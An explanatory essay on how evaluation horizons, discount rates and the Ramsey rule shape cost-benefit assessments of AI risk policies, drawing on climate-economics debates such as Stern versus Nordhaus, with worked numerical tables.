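# How the choice of evaluation horizon changes which AI risk policies look worthwhile

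## What the analysis compares, and why its endpoint matters

Cost-benefit analysis is a way to judge a policy by expressing its good and bad effects in money and comparing the totals. Governments use it for rules on road safety, pollution and medicine. Some economists and philosophers now apply it to the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which range from familiar accidents and misuse to existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

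Most policies against AI risk cost tax money or delay economic growth in the near term, but what they protect may last for decades or centuries. An analyst therefore has to choose an evaluation horizon, which is the last year whose costs and benefits count, and how much weight to give each year up to then. For example, if every year gets full weight, a programme that costs $20 billion now and yields $1 billion of benefits a year has a net loss of $10 billion over 10 years and a net gain of $10 billion over 30.

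### Money, lives and small chances

Economists usually apply a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which later costs and benefits count for less. At 3%, $100 due in ten years has a present value, or worth today, of about $74. Kelleher (2024), in *Temporal Discounting and Climate Change*, describes the rate as a hurdle, since at 3% giving up a dollar this year makes things better only if it brings more than $1.03 next year. To weight a more distant benefit, the analyst multiplies it by a discount factor, here 1/1.03, once for each year of delay.

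Economists disagree about how to set the discount rate, and much of the argument concerns the Ramsey rule, which calculates the rate from impatience and expected growth. Official rates differ too. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, report that the US Environmental Protection Agency uses 2% and 3%, while the White House office that reviews federal regulations tells agencies to use 3% and 7%.

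The analysis also needs a value of a statistical life, which is the sum that analysts use for preventing one expected death. They infer it from what people pay for small cuts in risk. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent, on average, one death. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million as its main figure for 2021, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. Some of the evidence comes from surveys and some from behaviour, such as what people spend on bike helmets and smoke alarms. US agencies rely mainly on how much more employers have to pay for dangerous work.

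In a cost-benefit analysis, an unlikely disaster is counted at its expected loss, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability. Shulman and Thornley apply this method to a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They assume the package lowers the chance that a catastrophe kills at least 5 billion people within the decade by 0.1 percentage points. With a world population under 9 billion, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the package would save about 181,500 lives in expectation among 330 million Americans. At $7 million per life, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. To be conservative, they assume that the entire benefit arrives at the end of the tenth year. Discounting at 7% reduces it to $646 billion, compared with costs of less than $400 billion.

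The probability in this calculation is hard to defend. Shulman and Thornley support their 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to imagine all the worlds that fit the present evidence and to agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 of every 1,000. That is a low bar, but whether the measures meet it is still a judgement call. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that the problem starts earlier, because analysts of AI risk cannot yet list the catastrophes to which they would assign probabilities and tend to infer future dangers only from past ones.

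The price put on a life is also less reliable when the risk is large. The wage studies concern risks of around 1 in 10,000, and the package above would cut each American's risk by 5.5 in 10,000, which is not far outside that range. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies the same method to a 1% risk of death. At $10 million a life, each person should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid that risk, more than the $85,000 that the US economy produces per person in a year. Jones cites Covid-19 as a real case of large-scale spending, since Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, but concedes that there is little sense that this response was optimal.

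### Gradual and abrupt endpoints

Truncation means giving zero weight to everything after a chosen year. An analysis truncated at 30 years includes year 30 but nothing later. A discount rate also reduces the weight of later years, but gradually.

The simplest case is a constant benefit *b* every year, forever. With continuous discounting at rate *r*, a benefit in year *t* has the weight e^(−rt). The present value of the benefits up to year *H* is then b(1 − e^(−rH))/r, and the present value of the whole stream is b/r. The first *H* years therefore account for a share of 1 − e^(−rH) of the total present value.

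| Discount rate | Share within 10 years | Share within 30 years | Share within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 3% | 26% | 59% | 95% |
| 7% | 50% | 88% | nearly 100% |

At a 7% discount rate, half the value of an endless benefit arrives in the first decade. Truncating the analysis at 100 years discards less than a tenth of one percent of the total, so that cut-off hardly matters. At 1%, the same cut-off discards 37%. By the formula b/r, the endless stream is worth 100 years of undiscounted benefit at 1%, 33 years at 3% and 14 years at 7%. For a constant benefit, a 7% rate with no endpoint therefore yields the same total as giving full weight to the first 14 years and none to later ones.

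The two choices together determine the break-even horizon, the shortest evaluation horizon at which a policy's counted benefits equal its costs. The $20 billion programme breaks even after 20 years with no discounting, about 22 years at a 1% discount rate and about 31 years at 3%. At 7% it never breaks even, however long the horizon, because even benefits that continue forever are worth only $14.3 billion.

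If the benefit grows at a yearly rate *g*, the analyst replaces *r* with *r* − *g*, so a 3% discount rate with 2% growth behaves like the 1% row of the table. If growth equals or exceeds the discount rate, the sum increases without limit as the horizon lengthens, so the total depends entirely on where the analyst stops. This matters for AI because many economists expect AI to speed up growth.

With any positive discount rate, the early gains from faster growth may outweigh later extinction, even when extinction is certain, as Growiec and Prettner (2025) point out in *The Economics of p(doom)*. In a crude example, AI doubles everyone's income until year *T* and then kills everyone, and the alternative is endless life at today's income. Gains and losses balance when e^(−rT) equals one half, where *r* is the discount rate. This happens at 10 years with a 7% rate, 23 years with 3% and 69 years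 with 1%. (The calculation counts dollars and ignores that the second dollar adds less to a person's welfare than the first.) With no discounting, no finite *T* is long enough for the gains to match the losses.

### When the risk falls due, and how much it would take

Arguments about how far ahead AI policy should look often confuse when a catastrophe might happen with how far into the future the lost life and welfare would have extended. A catastrophe in 2030 would be a near-term event, but the loss would include the years that a child born in 2029 would have lived into the next century and, for those who count future generations, all the life and welfare after that.

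Jones's model separates the time until the risk strikes from the span of life that would be lost. The risk strikes once, at the end of a period that Jones sets at 10 years and varies between 5 and 20. It destroys the rest of a person's life, which for a 40-year-old American is worth $10 million today, or about 180 times the yearly consumption of $56,000 per person. After ten years, that person has 30 years left instead of 40, which lowers the value to $7.5 million, and discounting at about 1% a year removes roughly another tenth. About 120 years' worth of consumption is still at stake.

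The value of a statistical life makes the two dates easy to confuse. An analysis counts it in the year of the death, but it covers all the years the person would have gone on to live. An analysis that stops in 2036 and prices deaths this way therefore includes decades of life after 2036, as Shulman and Thornley's ten-year sum does. They estimate that Americans already alive in 2025 would live about 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035.

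How soon the risk could arise depends largely on when AI systems become capable enough to cause a catastrophe, which is close according to several prominent forecasts from the second half of 2026. Many of these forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across the whole range of mental work. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that the founder of Google DeepMind had narrowed an earlier forecast to two or three years. In November, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026).

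Sceptics of short timelines no longer rule out AI systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated whether an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce such systems by that date. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil puts it at 10–20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

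The late end of the range comes from a panel of experts and practised forecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the panel's median date for AGI was 2050. The panel used a demanding definition, under which AI has to outperform top-decile experts on 90% of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost. The accuracy of recent forecasts gives some reason to lean earlier than 2050. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, had underestimated AI most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated how fast it would progress.

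These dates mark when a large risk could begin and are not forecasts of catastrophe. For the size of that risk, Jones cites a 2024 survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

The next table shows the weight left after discounting from the date of the catastrophe back to the end of 2026, using the same continuous formula. The last row shows the weight for damage a century away.

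| Loss begins in | At 1% | At 3% | At 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years (2029) | 97% | 91% | 81% |
| 14 years (2040) | 87% | 66% | 38% |
| 24 years (2050) | 79% | 49% | 19% |
| 100 years | 37% | 5% | 0.1% |

When a catastrophe is only a few years off, the evaluation horizon matters mainly because it determines how much of the loss the analyst counts. Raising the discount rate from 1% to 7% lowers the weight on welfare three years from now only from 97% to 81%. Counting more years of loss has a much larger effect. If the catastrophe ends a constant yearly flow of welfare, counting 100 years of that loss instead of 10 makes the total 6.6 times as large at a 1% rate, 3.7 times at 3%, and twice at 7%.

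This conclusion weakens as the assumed date of the catastrophe moves later. If the catastrophe occurs in 2050, discounting at 7% for the delay alone removes four-fifths of the loss, however long the loss lasts. A ten-year cutoff would exclude the catastrophe entirely. When the date is uncertain, it is better to spread the probability over the years and discount each year's portion separately than to pick a single date.

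### Three policies and their dates

Spending on safety research has the simplest profile. The costs are budgeted spending that starts now and continues for some years. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion over a decade for US work on AI safety and governance, while Jones's model supports sums many times larger. The main benefit is a lower chance of catastrophe when the risk arrives. The research has to be funded and succeed before then, so an earlier date raises the present value of success but may lower its probability.

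Delaying the deployment of advanced AI requires little government spending, but it also delays the benefits. Shulman and Thornley mention consumer goods and cures for disease that people alive today might miss under very cautious regulation, and some of those people would die waiting. The size of this loss also depends on the endpoint. If AI brings a constant flow of benefits, a one-year delay loses one year of that flow, close to the deployment date. If AI permanently raises growth, the economy stays a year behind where it would have been, and the loss continues for as long as the growth does. A longer evaluation horizon therefore adds to the losses from delay as well as the benefits, so it does not automatically favour caution. Jones notes that, in earlier work on this trade-off, fairly large one-time risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced mortality.

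A reporting or audit rule is a much smaller intervention. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* examines one in the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The costs, staff time and paperwork, recur every year. Some benefits come early, as regulators and companies correct ordinary failures sooner. Another benefit, a slightly lower chance of catastrophe, may come later or not at all.

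If the early benefits alone cover the costs, the analyst can leave the long-run question open. Shulman and Thornley make this argument about pandemics. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth up to $32 billion a year, with no assumption about extinction. Whether an AI reporting rule can be justified the same way depends on how much harm ordinary incidents do and how many of them the reports prevent.

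### The climate precedent

Climate policy is the obvious place to look for guidance. As Kelleher describes it, people alive now must pay, at least at first, to reduce harms that will mostly fall in the very distant future. Economists have argued for decades over how to weigh such harms. Much of that work feeds into the social cost of carbon, the present value of the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk*, legal scholars Wiener and Rowell (2025) have begun to draw lessons for AI from climate change policy.

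AI and climate risk are alike in more than timing. *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the magazine Resources, observes that both risks are global and could be irreversible. It borrows the economist Martin Weitzman's argument that climate damage is uncertain enough, and at the extreme bad enough, to justify strong policy even if catastrophe is unlikely. Lawfare, an outlet on law and security, notes that policymakers have acted on climate change and pandemics without full quantification, although it judges the uncertainty about AI to be greater at present.

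Timing is also the first respect in which the climate precedent doesn't fit AI. The Resources article places the greatest climate risks decades or even centuries away, and the scenarios that some AI experts describe several years away. An analyst who discounts at 1% a year gives a harm 100 years away about 400 times the weight that an analyst who uses 7% does, but for a harm three years away the ratio is 1.2. The choice of discount rate, which dominates debate in climate economics, therefore matters much less when discounting for the date of an AI catastrophe. It matters just as much as in climate economics when the analyst values what the catastrophe would take away.

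The form of the damage differs as well. A typical climate calculation adds up many moderate losses. Each tonne of carbon dioxide does a little more harm to a world that carries on, so economists can price it by the tonne. Their discount rate is based on a path along which people go on consuming, usually more each year, and an existential catastrophe would end that path. AI risk has no natural unit like the tonne, so a typical calculation has to use a change in the probability of losing everything at once, and that probability is disputed. The difference is one of degree, since Weitzman's concern was that climate change might produce a catastrophe, and AI can also do gradual harm, for instance by displacing workers.

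When harm is gradual, governments can also correct their policies, for example by revising a carbon price as evidence on damage comes in. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argues that for rare catastrophes the best reason to act in advance is the inability to learn from experience, more than uncertainty as such. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), which covers climate and AI together, recommends scheduled review and updating as the default for new technologies, with scenario planning for extreme outcomes. Scheduled review suits a reporting rule, because the reports supply new evidence every year. It helps less in assessing measures against extinction, because the analyst has to settle on a probability and how long a period of loss to count before any such event has occurred.

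## Choosing the discount rate

Climate economists who disagree about how fast to cut emissions mostly use the same formula for the discount rate but put different numbers into it. The formula is called the Ramsey rule, after Frank Ramsey, who asked in 1928 how much of its income a nation should save. One of its inputs is economic growth, which AI could push far above the 1% to 2% a year that climate and government analysts usually assume.

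### How the Ramsey rule works

The Ramsey rule combines two reasons to count a future dollar for less than a present one. One is pure time preference, which gives less weight to later welfare only because it is later. The other is a wealth effect. If people in the future are richer, an extra dollar will add less to their welfare than it adds to someone's today.

Gollier (2024), in *Discounting*, explains the wealth effect by imagining that Croesus consumes twice as much as John, and that a policy would take one dollar from John and give a larger sum to Croesus. Gollier asks how large that sum must be for people to accept the policy before they know which of the two they will be, and supposes the answer is four dollars. In an economy that grows by 2% a year, consumption doubles in about 35 years, so people today are in John's position and people 35 years from now are in Croesus's. A dollar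 invested today should therefore return at least four dollars after 35 years, or 4% a year.

In symbols, let *c* be consumption per person, and suppose that one extra dollar adds c^(−η) to a person's welfare. The elasticity η (eta) measures how fast extra consumption loses value. With η = 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the welfare that an extra dollar brings. With η = 2 it cuts it to a quarter, as in Gollier's story. Pure time preference, δ (delta), lowers the weight on welfare in year *t* to e^(−δt). Compared with a dollar today, a dollar in year *t* is then worth

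e^(−δt) × (c(t)/c(0))^(−η).

If consumption grows steadily at rate *g*, the ratio c(t)/c(0) equals e^(gt), and the whole expression becomes e^(−(δ + ηg)t). This is the weight that comes from discounting at the rate

r = δ + ηg.

The growth rate *g* is a forecast, but δ and η are partly ethical choices, and Dasgupta (2006) stresses that they are separate ones. Time preference (δ) sets how much to discount future people's welfare solely because they live later, while the elasticity (η) sets how much less to value extra consumption when it goes to richer people, whenever they live. Someone who thinks birth dates are morally irrelevant will set δ at zero, but may still want a high discount rate because they strongly dislike inequality and expect future people to be richer.

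Kelleher distinguishes the return that this formula requires of a project from the return that investors actually earn. The two are equal only if the economy is already on the best available path, so an analyst who infers δ and η from interest rates has to assume that society already saves and invests the right amount.

### Stern against Nordhaus

The best-known dispute over these numbers began in 2006, when the economist Nicholas Stern reviewed the economics of climate change for the British government. The *Stern Review* set pure time preference at 0.1%, solely to account for the chance that humanity dies out. With an elasticity of 1 and average growth of 1.3%, the discount rate came to 1.4%. The *Review* urged sharp and immediate cuts in emissions.

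William Nordhaus, who built one of the main models of climate and the economy, used a baseline rate of 5.5%, including 1.5% for pure time preference. The remaining four percentage points reflect the wealth effect, which an elasticity of 2 multiplied by growth of 2% would give. His model showed smaller damages and supported a more moderate start.

| | *Stern Review* | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.1% | 1.5% |
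| Wealth effect (ηg) | 1.3% | 4% |
| Discount rate | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Weight on a dollar 100 years away | 25% | 0.4% |
| Pace of action | Sharp, immediate cuts | More moderate cuts |

Preventing $1 trillion of damage a century from now is worth $247 billion today at Stern's discount rate and $4 billion at Nordhaus's. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Nordhaus attributed the difference between the two results to the discount rate rather than to climate science or modelling. Nordhaus (2007), in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, concluded that the case for extreme immediate action depended decisively on near-zero time preference "combined with a specific utility function", meaning the choice of η.

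Time preference accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates, and the wealth effect accounts for the other 2.7. If Stern had kept the near-zero time preference and the growth forecast but set the elasticity at 3, the rate would have been 4%.

Tol and Yohe (2006) agreed that a very low discount rate raised Stern's damage figures, and called that choice debatable. They criticised two other causes more harshly, arguing that the *Review* counted risk twice and assumed that people's vulnerability to climate change would stay constant for two centuries or more. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was also sceptical of the low rate, but thought economists were much less certain about the right one than they usually admitted.

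Stern maintained his position in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change* (2013), blaming errors in the standard approach partly on too little attention to how large the damage could be. The size of the damage matters because the growth rate *g* is only a forecast. Severe enough damage would leave future people less rich than the analyst assumed, which would weaken the reason for discounting their losses.

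### Ethics or markets

The dispute arises because Stern and Nordhaus disagree about where a discount rate should come from. Stern thinks analysts should choose δ and η by ethical argument, while Nordhaus thinks the rate should match the returns that people accept in real markets.

The best argument for market rates is that the money could be invested instead. Cato's article gives the example of spending $10 trillion now to prevent $100 trillion of climate damage in 100 years. If the same $10 trillion could earn a safe 3% a year, it would grow to over $190 trillion, more than enough to compensate the victims. At 2% it would grow to only about $70 trillion, and preventing the damage would be the better investment.

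However, the argument depends on an investment that can carry the money to the victims. As the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has objected, no safe asset matures over the centuries in which climate damage unfolds. Current governments also cannot stop later ones from spending the fund.

The objection is weaker for AI in one way, because bonds that mature in three or ten years do exist. But the compensation argument fails for extinction, because nobody would be left to compensate. Society also can't save now and use the proceeds to buy safety research later if the dangerous systems arrive along with the wealth.

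Defenders of market rates also appeal to legitimacy. Nordhaus accused Stern of "Government House utilitarianism", in which experts impose a set of values on everybody else, whereas market rates at least reflect choices that ordinary people make. Critics reply that those choices are about how savers spread spending over their own lives, not how much to leave to strangers. Future people take no part in today's markets, and poor people take little part because they have more urgent uses for money. Including future people would probably lower the rate and including the poor would raise it, so it is unclear whether market rates are too high or too low.

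Market data don't determine a single discount rate. Nordhaus's more recent work uses 4.5% and the Biden administration used 2%. Both started from the same US Treasury yields but allowed for uncertainty and risk differently.

Kelleher defends one use of interest rates against the philosophers. If the aim is only to find the tax at which polluters pay for the harm they do, given who holds the right to pollute, the analyst has to work out what future victims would pay present polluters to stop. The analyst discounts that payment at the interest rate because polluters use that rate to compare later payments with present ones. This doesn't require ranking whole futures as better or worse. But the relevant interest rates are those of an economy that has already priced the pollution, which today's economy has not. The framework also suits a continuing flow of emissions better than extinction, whose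 victims could never collect or make a payment.

### The case against pure time preference

Ramsey called discounting later welfare "ethically indefensible", and many philosophers and economists agree. At a discount rate of 1.5% a year, welfare 50 years from now counts about half as much as the same welfare today, and welfare 300 years from now counts about 1% as much. Stern's postscript to the *Review* imagined a grandparent telling a grandchild that the child's consumption mattered less than half as much, simply because it came later. Gollier sets this discount rate, δ, at zero between generations and compares any other choice to racism.

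An analogy with distance supports the same conclusion. Someone who gives to charity may refuse to give everything away, but would not save one stranger instead of two just because the one is nearer. Discounting by date leads to this kind of choice. At any fixed positive rate, preventing a small disaster in 100 years can take priority over preventing a far larger one later, even though almost everyone now alive will be dead before either happens.

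Koopmans and other economists found that if investment earns a positive return and the future is endless, giving equal weight to all generations can require people today to postpone all their consumption for the sake of later generations. This persuaded the Nobel laureate Kenneth Arrow that δ should be positive. Gollier replies that the future is not endless, since the Sun will not last forever. A more direct reply is to limit how much sacrifice morality can demand of anyone, then do as much good as possible within that limit, regardless of when the benefits occur.

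Beckerman and Hepburn, in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, offer a different defence. They describe a tradition, which they trace to David Hume, in which people may care more about those close to them, as parents do about their children, and concern for descendants may fade as the generations grow more remote. This fairly describes how many people think, but it supports a steady yearly decline in concern less well, because strangers born in 2300 and 2400 are about equally remote from anyone alive now.

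HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, has adopted a compromise. Its *Discounting* (2026) sets pure time preference at 0.5%. For projects that run beyond 50 years, analysts must repeat the calculation without pure time preference and report the difference as wealth that it transfers from the future to the present.

If an AI catastrophe is only a few years away, discounting for time preference reduces its weight only slightly, and giving extra weight to people now alive strengthens the case for prevention, since they would be among the victims. The philosophical dispute over discounting matters much more for the welfare that would be lost in later centuries.

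### One tonne of carbon at three rates

Official estimates of the social cost of carbon show how much all this affects a policy figure. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) combines both traditions: it uses the Ramsey formula but picks the parameters so that the rate in the first decade matches market evidence, after which the rate falls. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) gives these values for one tonne of carbon dioxide, in 2020 dollars:

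| Near-term discount rate | Emitted in 2020 | Emitted in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $120 | $140 |
| 2.0% | $190 | $230 |
| 1.5% | $340 | $380 |

Lowering the discount rate by one percentage point nearly triples the value of avoiding a tonne of emissions in 2020. A rule that costs $200 for each tonne it avoids would fail a cost-benefit test at the two higher rates and pass easily at 1.5%.

US politics has moved the figure even further. The Obama administration's estimate was $42. The first Trump administration cut it to $7 or less, partly by raising the discount rate and partly by trying to count only damage within the United States. The Biden administration raised it to $51 and then to $190. In January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14154, which, the Cato Institute reports, directs federal agencies to stop considering the social cost of carbon when they assess regulations.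 Cato's article criticises one camp for presenting an ethical choice as science and the other for refusing to make an estimate.

Even for carbon, the discount rate explains only part of the variation in cost estimates. *Synthesis of Evidence Yields High Social Cost of Carbon* (Moore, Drupp and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,823 published estimates from 147 studies. The estimates averaged $231 a tonne at discount rates below 2.5% and $107 at higher rates. Discounting was the largest source of variation, but it accounted for only 25% of the variation the analysis could explain. The choice of model, together with uncertainty about models, accounted for nearly as much. Nordhaus's explanation of the dispute with Stern therefore doesn't extend to climate economics as a whole.

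### What rapid AI growth does to the rate

With an elasticity of 1.25 and time preference of 0.5%, the Ramsey rule gives a discount rate of 3% when consumption per person grows at an ordinary 2% a year (0.5% + 1.25 × 2%). If AI raised growth to 10%, the rate would be 13%, and at 30% growth it would be 38%.

These rates are far higher than official ones, but they follow from the same reasoning as Gollier's story. Ten years of 10% growth would make people 2.7 times as rich, and ten years of 30% growth would make them 20 times as rich, so an extra dollar would then add little to their welfare. A dollar due in ten years is worth 74 cents today at a rate of 3%, 27 cents at 13% and about 2 cents at 38%.

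The effect lasts even if growth slows. If AI makes everyone ten times richer and growth then stops, the wealth effect alone makes an extra dollar from then on worth about as much as 6 cents today.

An analyst also has to use the same growth forecast for the discount rate and the benefits. Treasury yields reflect rapid AI growth only to the extent that investors expect it. If the analyst takes a 2% discount rate from the bond market but assumes the benefits of AI grow at 10%, the total discounted benefits rise without limit as the horizon lengthens, purely because the two assumptions conflict.

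The rule also assumes that growth reaches the people whose costs and benefits the analyst is counting. If AI enriches the owners of computing equipment while a displaced worker's consumption falls by 2% a year, the rate for that worker is 0.5% − 2.5%, or −2%. An extra dollar later would do that worker more good than a dollar now. Gollier makes the general point that consistency requires the same concern about inequality within a generation as between generations, although most policy analyses apply it only over time. A single high rate based on average growth would undervalue measures that protect people who don't share in that growth.

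### Why lives don't shrink like dollars

A 13% discount rate seems to make future deaths almost irrelevant. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.8 million. Discounted over ten years, that value falls to $3.2 million at 13% and about $260,000 at 38%.

It is a mistake to hold the value of safety constant while incomes grow. Richer people pay more to reduce their risk of dying because each dollar matters less to them. If the value of preventing a death rises in line with income, ten years of 10% growth raise it from $11.8 million to $32 million. Discounting the $32 million at 13% gives $8.7 million, nearly three times the result with a constant value.

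Gollier subtracts such growth in value from the discount rate. The table's figures for lives use the same adjustment, again with a time preference of 0.5% and an elasticity of 1.25.

| Growth | Rate for money | Rate for lives, if their value rises in line with income | Rate for lives, if their value rises 1.25 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 13% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 38% | 8% | 0.5% |

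The last column follows from the theory behind the Ramsey rule if a year of life always brings the same welfare. The analyst converts that welfare to dollars by dividing it by the welfare that one dollar brings in the same year. Discounting then multiplies the result by the welfare value of a future dollar relative to a present one. The value of the future dollar cancels out, so only time preference remains. If life in a richer world is also more enjoyable, the present value of a future year is even higher.

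Real willingness to pay may rise more slowly than this. If so, part of the growth term remains, as in the third column, where 30% growth still gives a discount rate of 8%. The results of an AI analysis that assumes very rapid growth therefore depend heavily on how fast people's willingness to pay for safety rises with income.

The UK already discounts lives and money at different rates. HM Treasury's standard rate of 3.5% is made up of 0.5% for pure time preference, 1% for catastrophic risk and 2% for the wealth effect, which is an elasticity of 1 multiplied by growth of 2%. For effects on life and health, it drops the wealth effect and uses 1.5%, reasoning that extra years of life do not bring less welfare as incomes rise. At these rates, £1 million of benefits 30 years from now has a present value of £356,000 if the benefits are ordinary ones and £640,000 if they are health benefits. If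 growth rose to 10%, the same formula would give 11.5% for money and still 1.5% for health.

Analysts count the same adjustment twice if they use the lower discount rate because people value safety more as their incomes rise, and also raise the value they assign to each life from one year to the next.

### Which AI policies each rate favours

For safety research, choosing between a money rate and a life rate can matter more than choosing between Stern and Nordhaus. If a catastrophe would end a constant yearly flow of welfare that would otherwise continue forever, the loss equals less than eight years of that welfare when discounted at 13%, compared with 67 years at 1.5%. Rapid growth alone is therefore no reason to spend less on preventing deaths, provided that people's demand for safety keeps pace with their incomes. A near-zero δ strengthens the case for this spending, but mainly for analysts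 who also count the distant future.

A low discount rate, like a long horizon, does not automatically support delaying AI. If delay postpones cures, the analyst should discount the lives lost while waiting at the same low rate as the lives that caution might save. Delay also postpones income, and the 13% rate can make that loss look too small. If a delay leaves the economy permanently behind a path of 10% growth, the yearly loss also grows at 10%, so the net discount rate is only 3%. With an elasticity of 1 instead of 1.25, the net rate falls to 0.5%, and the present value of the lost income is six times as large. Supporters of delay therefore have a reason to prefer a high elasticity, and opponents a low one. In climate policy, by contrast, a high elasticity usually weakens the case for caution.

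High market-based discount rates favor measures that pay off quickly. If a reporting rule prevents ordinary failures two years after companies bear its costs, its benefits must exceed those costs by about 6% to justify the rule at a rate of 3%, and by nearly 30% at a rate of 13%. A rule whose benefits after two years are twice its costs passes at either rate.

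## Letting the rate fall with time

An analyst who cannot decide between discount rates of 1% and 7% can reasonably use the average, 4%, for costs and benefits a few years away. But as the economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1998, using that average over a century gives far too little weight to the future. His argument is the main reason some governments use a declining discount rate, in which the yearly rate is lower for more distant years.

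### Averaging weights instead of rates

Suppose the correct discount rate is constant and equally likely to be 1% or 7%. A policy that prevents $1,000 of damage 100 years from now is worth $368 today at 1% and 91 cents at 7%, so its expected present value is about $184. Discounting at the average rate of 4% gives $18, a tenth as much.

The analyst should therefore average the weights and not the rates. The effective rate is the single rate that produces the average weight. For year *t* it is

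R(t) = −(1/t) × ln(½e^(−0.01t) + ½e^(−0.07t)).

| Years ahead | Weight at 1% | Weight at 7% | Average weight | Effective rate | Average weight compared with a flat 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.497 | 0.701 | 3.6% | 1.05 times |
| 30 | 0.741 | 0.122 | 0.432 | 2.8% | 1.4 times |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.001 | 0.184 | 1.7% | 10 times |
| 200 | 0.135 | almost 0 | 0.068 | 1.3% | 200 times |

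The effective rate falls because the 7% case soon contributes almost nothing to the average. By year 100, nearly all of the average comes from the 1% case. Even a 1 in 10 chance of a 1% rate would give year 100 a weight of 0.038, about twice what a rate known to be 4% would give.

In practice, economists disagree about as widely as in this example. When Weitzman asked more than 2,000 of them which rate they would use for climate projects, the answers averaged about 4%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

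For an AI catastrophe three years away, the effective rate is still 3.9%, so the falling rate matters much more for valuing what would be lost afterwards. An endless constant benefit is worth 25 years of that benefit at a flat 4%, but 57 years when the analyst averages over 1% and 7%. Stopping the count at 100 years discards 2% of the total in the first case and 32% in the second. A falling rate therefore makes the choice of evaluation horizon more important. It also brings the break-even horizon closer, from 40 years to about 32 for the $20 billion programme that yields $1 billion a year.

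### Uncertainty about growth

A second argument for falling rates concerns the growth term in the Ramsey rule. Nobody knows how fast consumption will grow over the next century. An extra dollar does more good if growth is slow, so the slow-growth cases get the most weight in the average.

Uncertainty about growth makes the discount rate fall with time only if growth is persistent, so that a slow decade makes further slow decades more likely. If each year's growth were independent of earlier years, good and bad years would largely cancel out over a century, and the uncertainty would lower the rate by the same amount for every year.

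The formula shows the difference. Let *V(t)* be the variance of total growth over *t* years, measured in logarithms and assumed to follow a bell curve. With average growth ḡ, the effective rate is

R(t) = δ + ηḡ − η²V(t)/(2t).

The final term is constant when each year's growth is independent of the last, because *V(t)* then rises in proportion to *t*. If growth is persistent, *V(t)* rises faster than *t*, so the final term gets larger and the rate falls.

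Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review* for the UK Treasury, used British consumption data from 1830 to 2025 to test whether growth is persistent enough to justify a falling discount rate. The ordinary ups and downs in the data were too small and too short-lived to produce much of a decline. Only uncertainty about which long-run growth regime the economy will be in had a strong effect. On that basis, they estimate that the rate for risk-free benefits should fall by 0.75 percentage points over the first 100 years and little after that.

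Their survey of experts and other stakeholders gives some support, since many respondents expected growth to fall from 1.5% to 1% over the next century. But expecting slower growth is different from being uncertain about growth. With an elasticity of 1.25, this slowdown would lower the discount rate by about 0.6 percentage points even if everyone were sure of it.

### What AI adds to the uncertainty

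Two centuries of British data include no growth as fast as AI might bring. Freeman and Groom treat 1% to 1.75% a year as the plausible range for UK growth, whereas some AI scenarios involve 10% or more. That much uncertainty should make the discount rate fall faster with time, but distant rates will not necessarily be low.

The next table applies the Ramsey rule with a time preference of 0.5% and an elasticity of 1.25. Each growth rate, once it begins, continues for the whole century.

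| Belief about growth | Effective rate, year 10 | Year 30 | Year 100 | Weight in year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for certain | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 0.05 |
| Equal chances of 2% and 10% | 6.8% | 5.1% | 3.7% | 0.02 |
| 45% chance of 2%, 45% of 10%, 10% of −1% | 5.7% | 3.8% | 1.5% | 0.23 |

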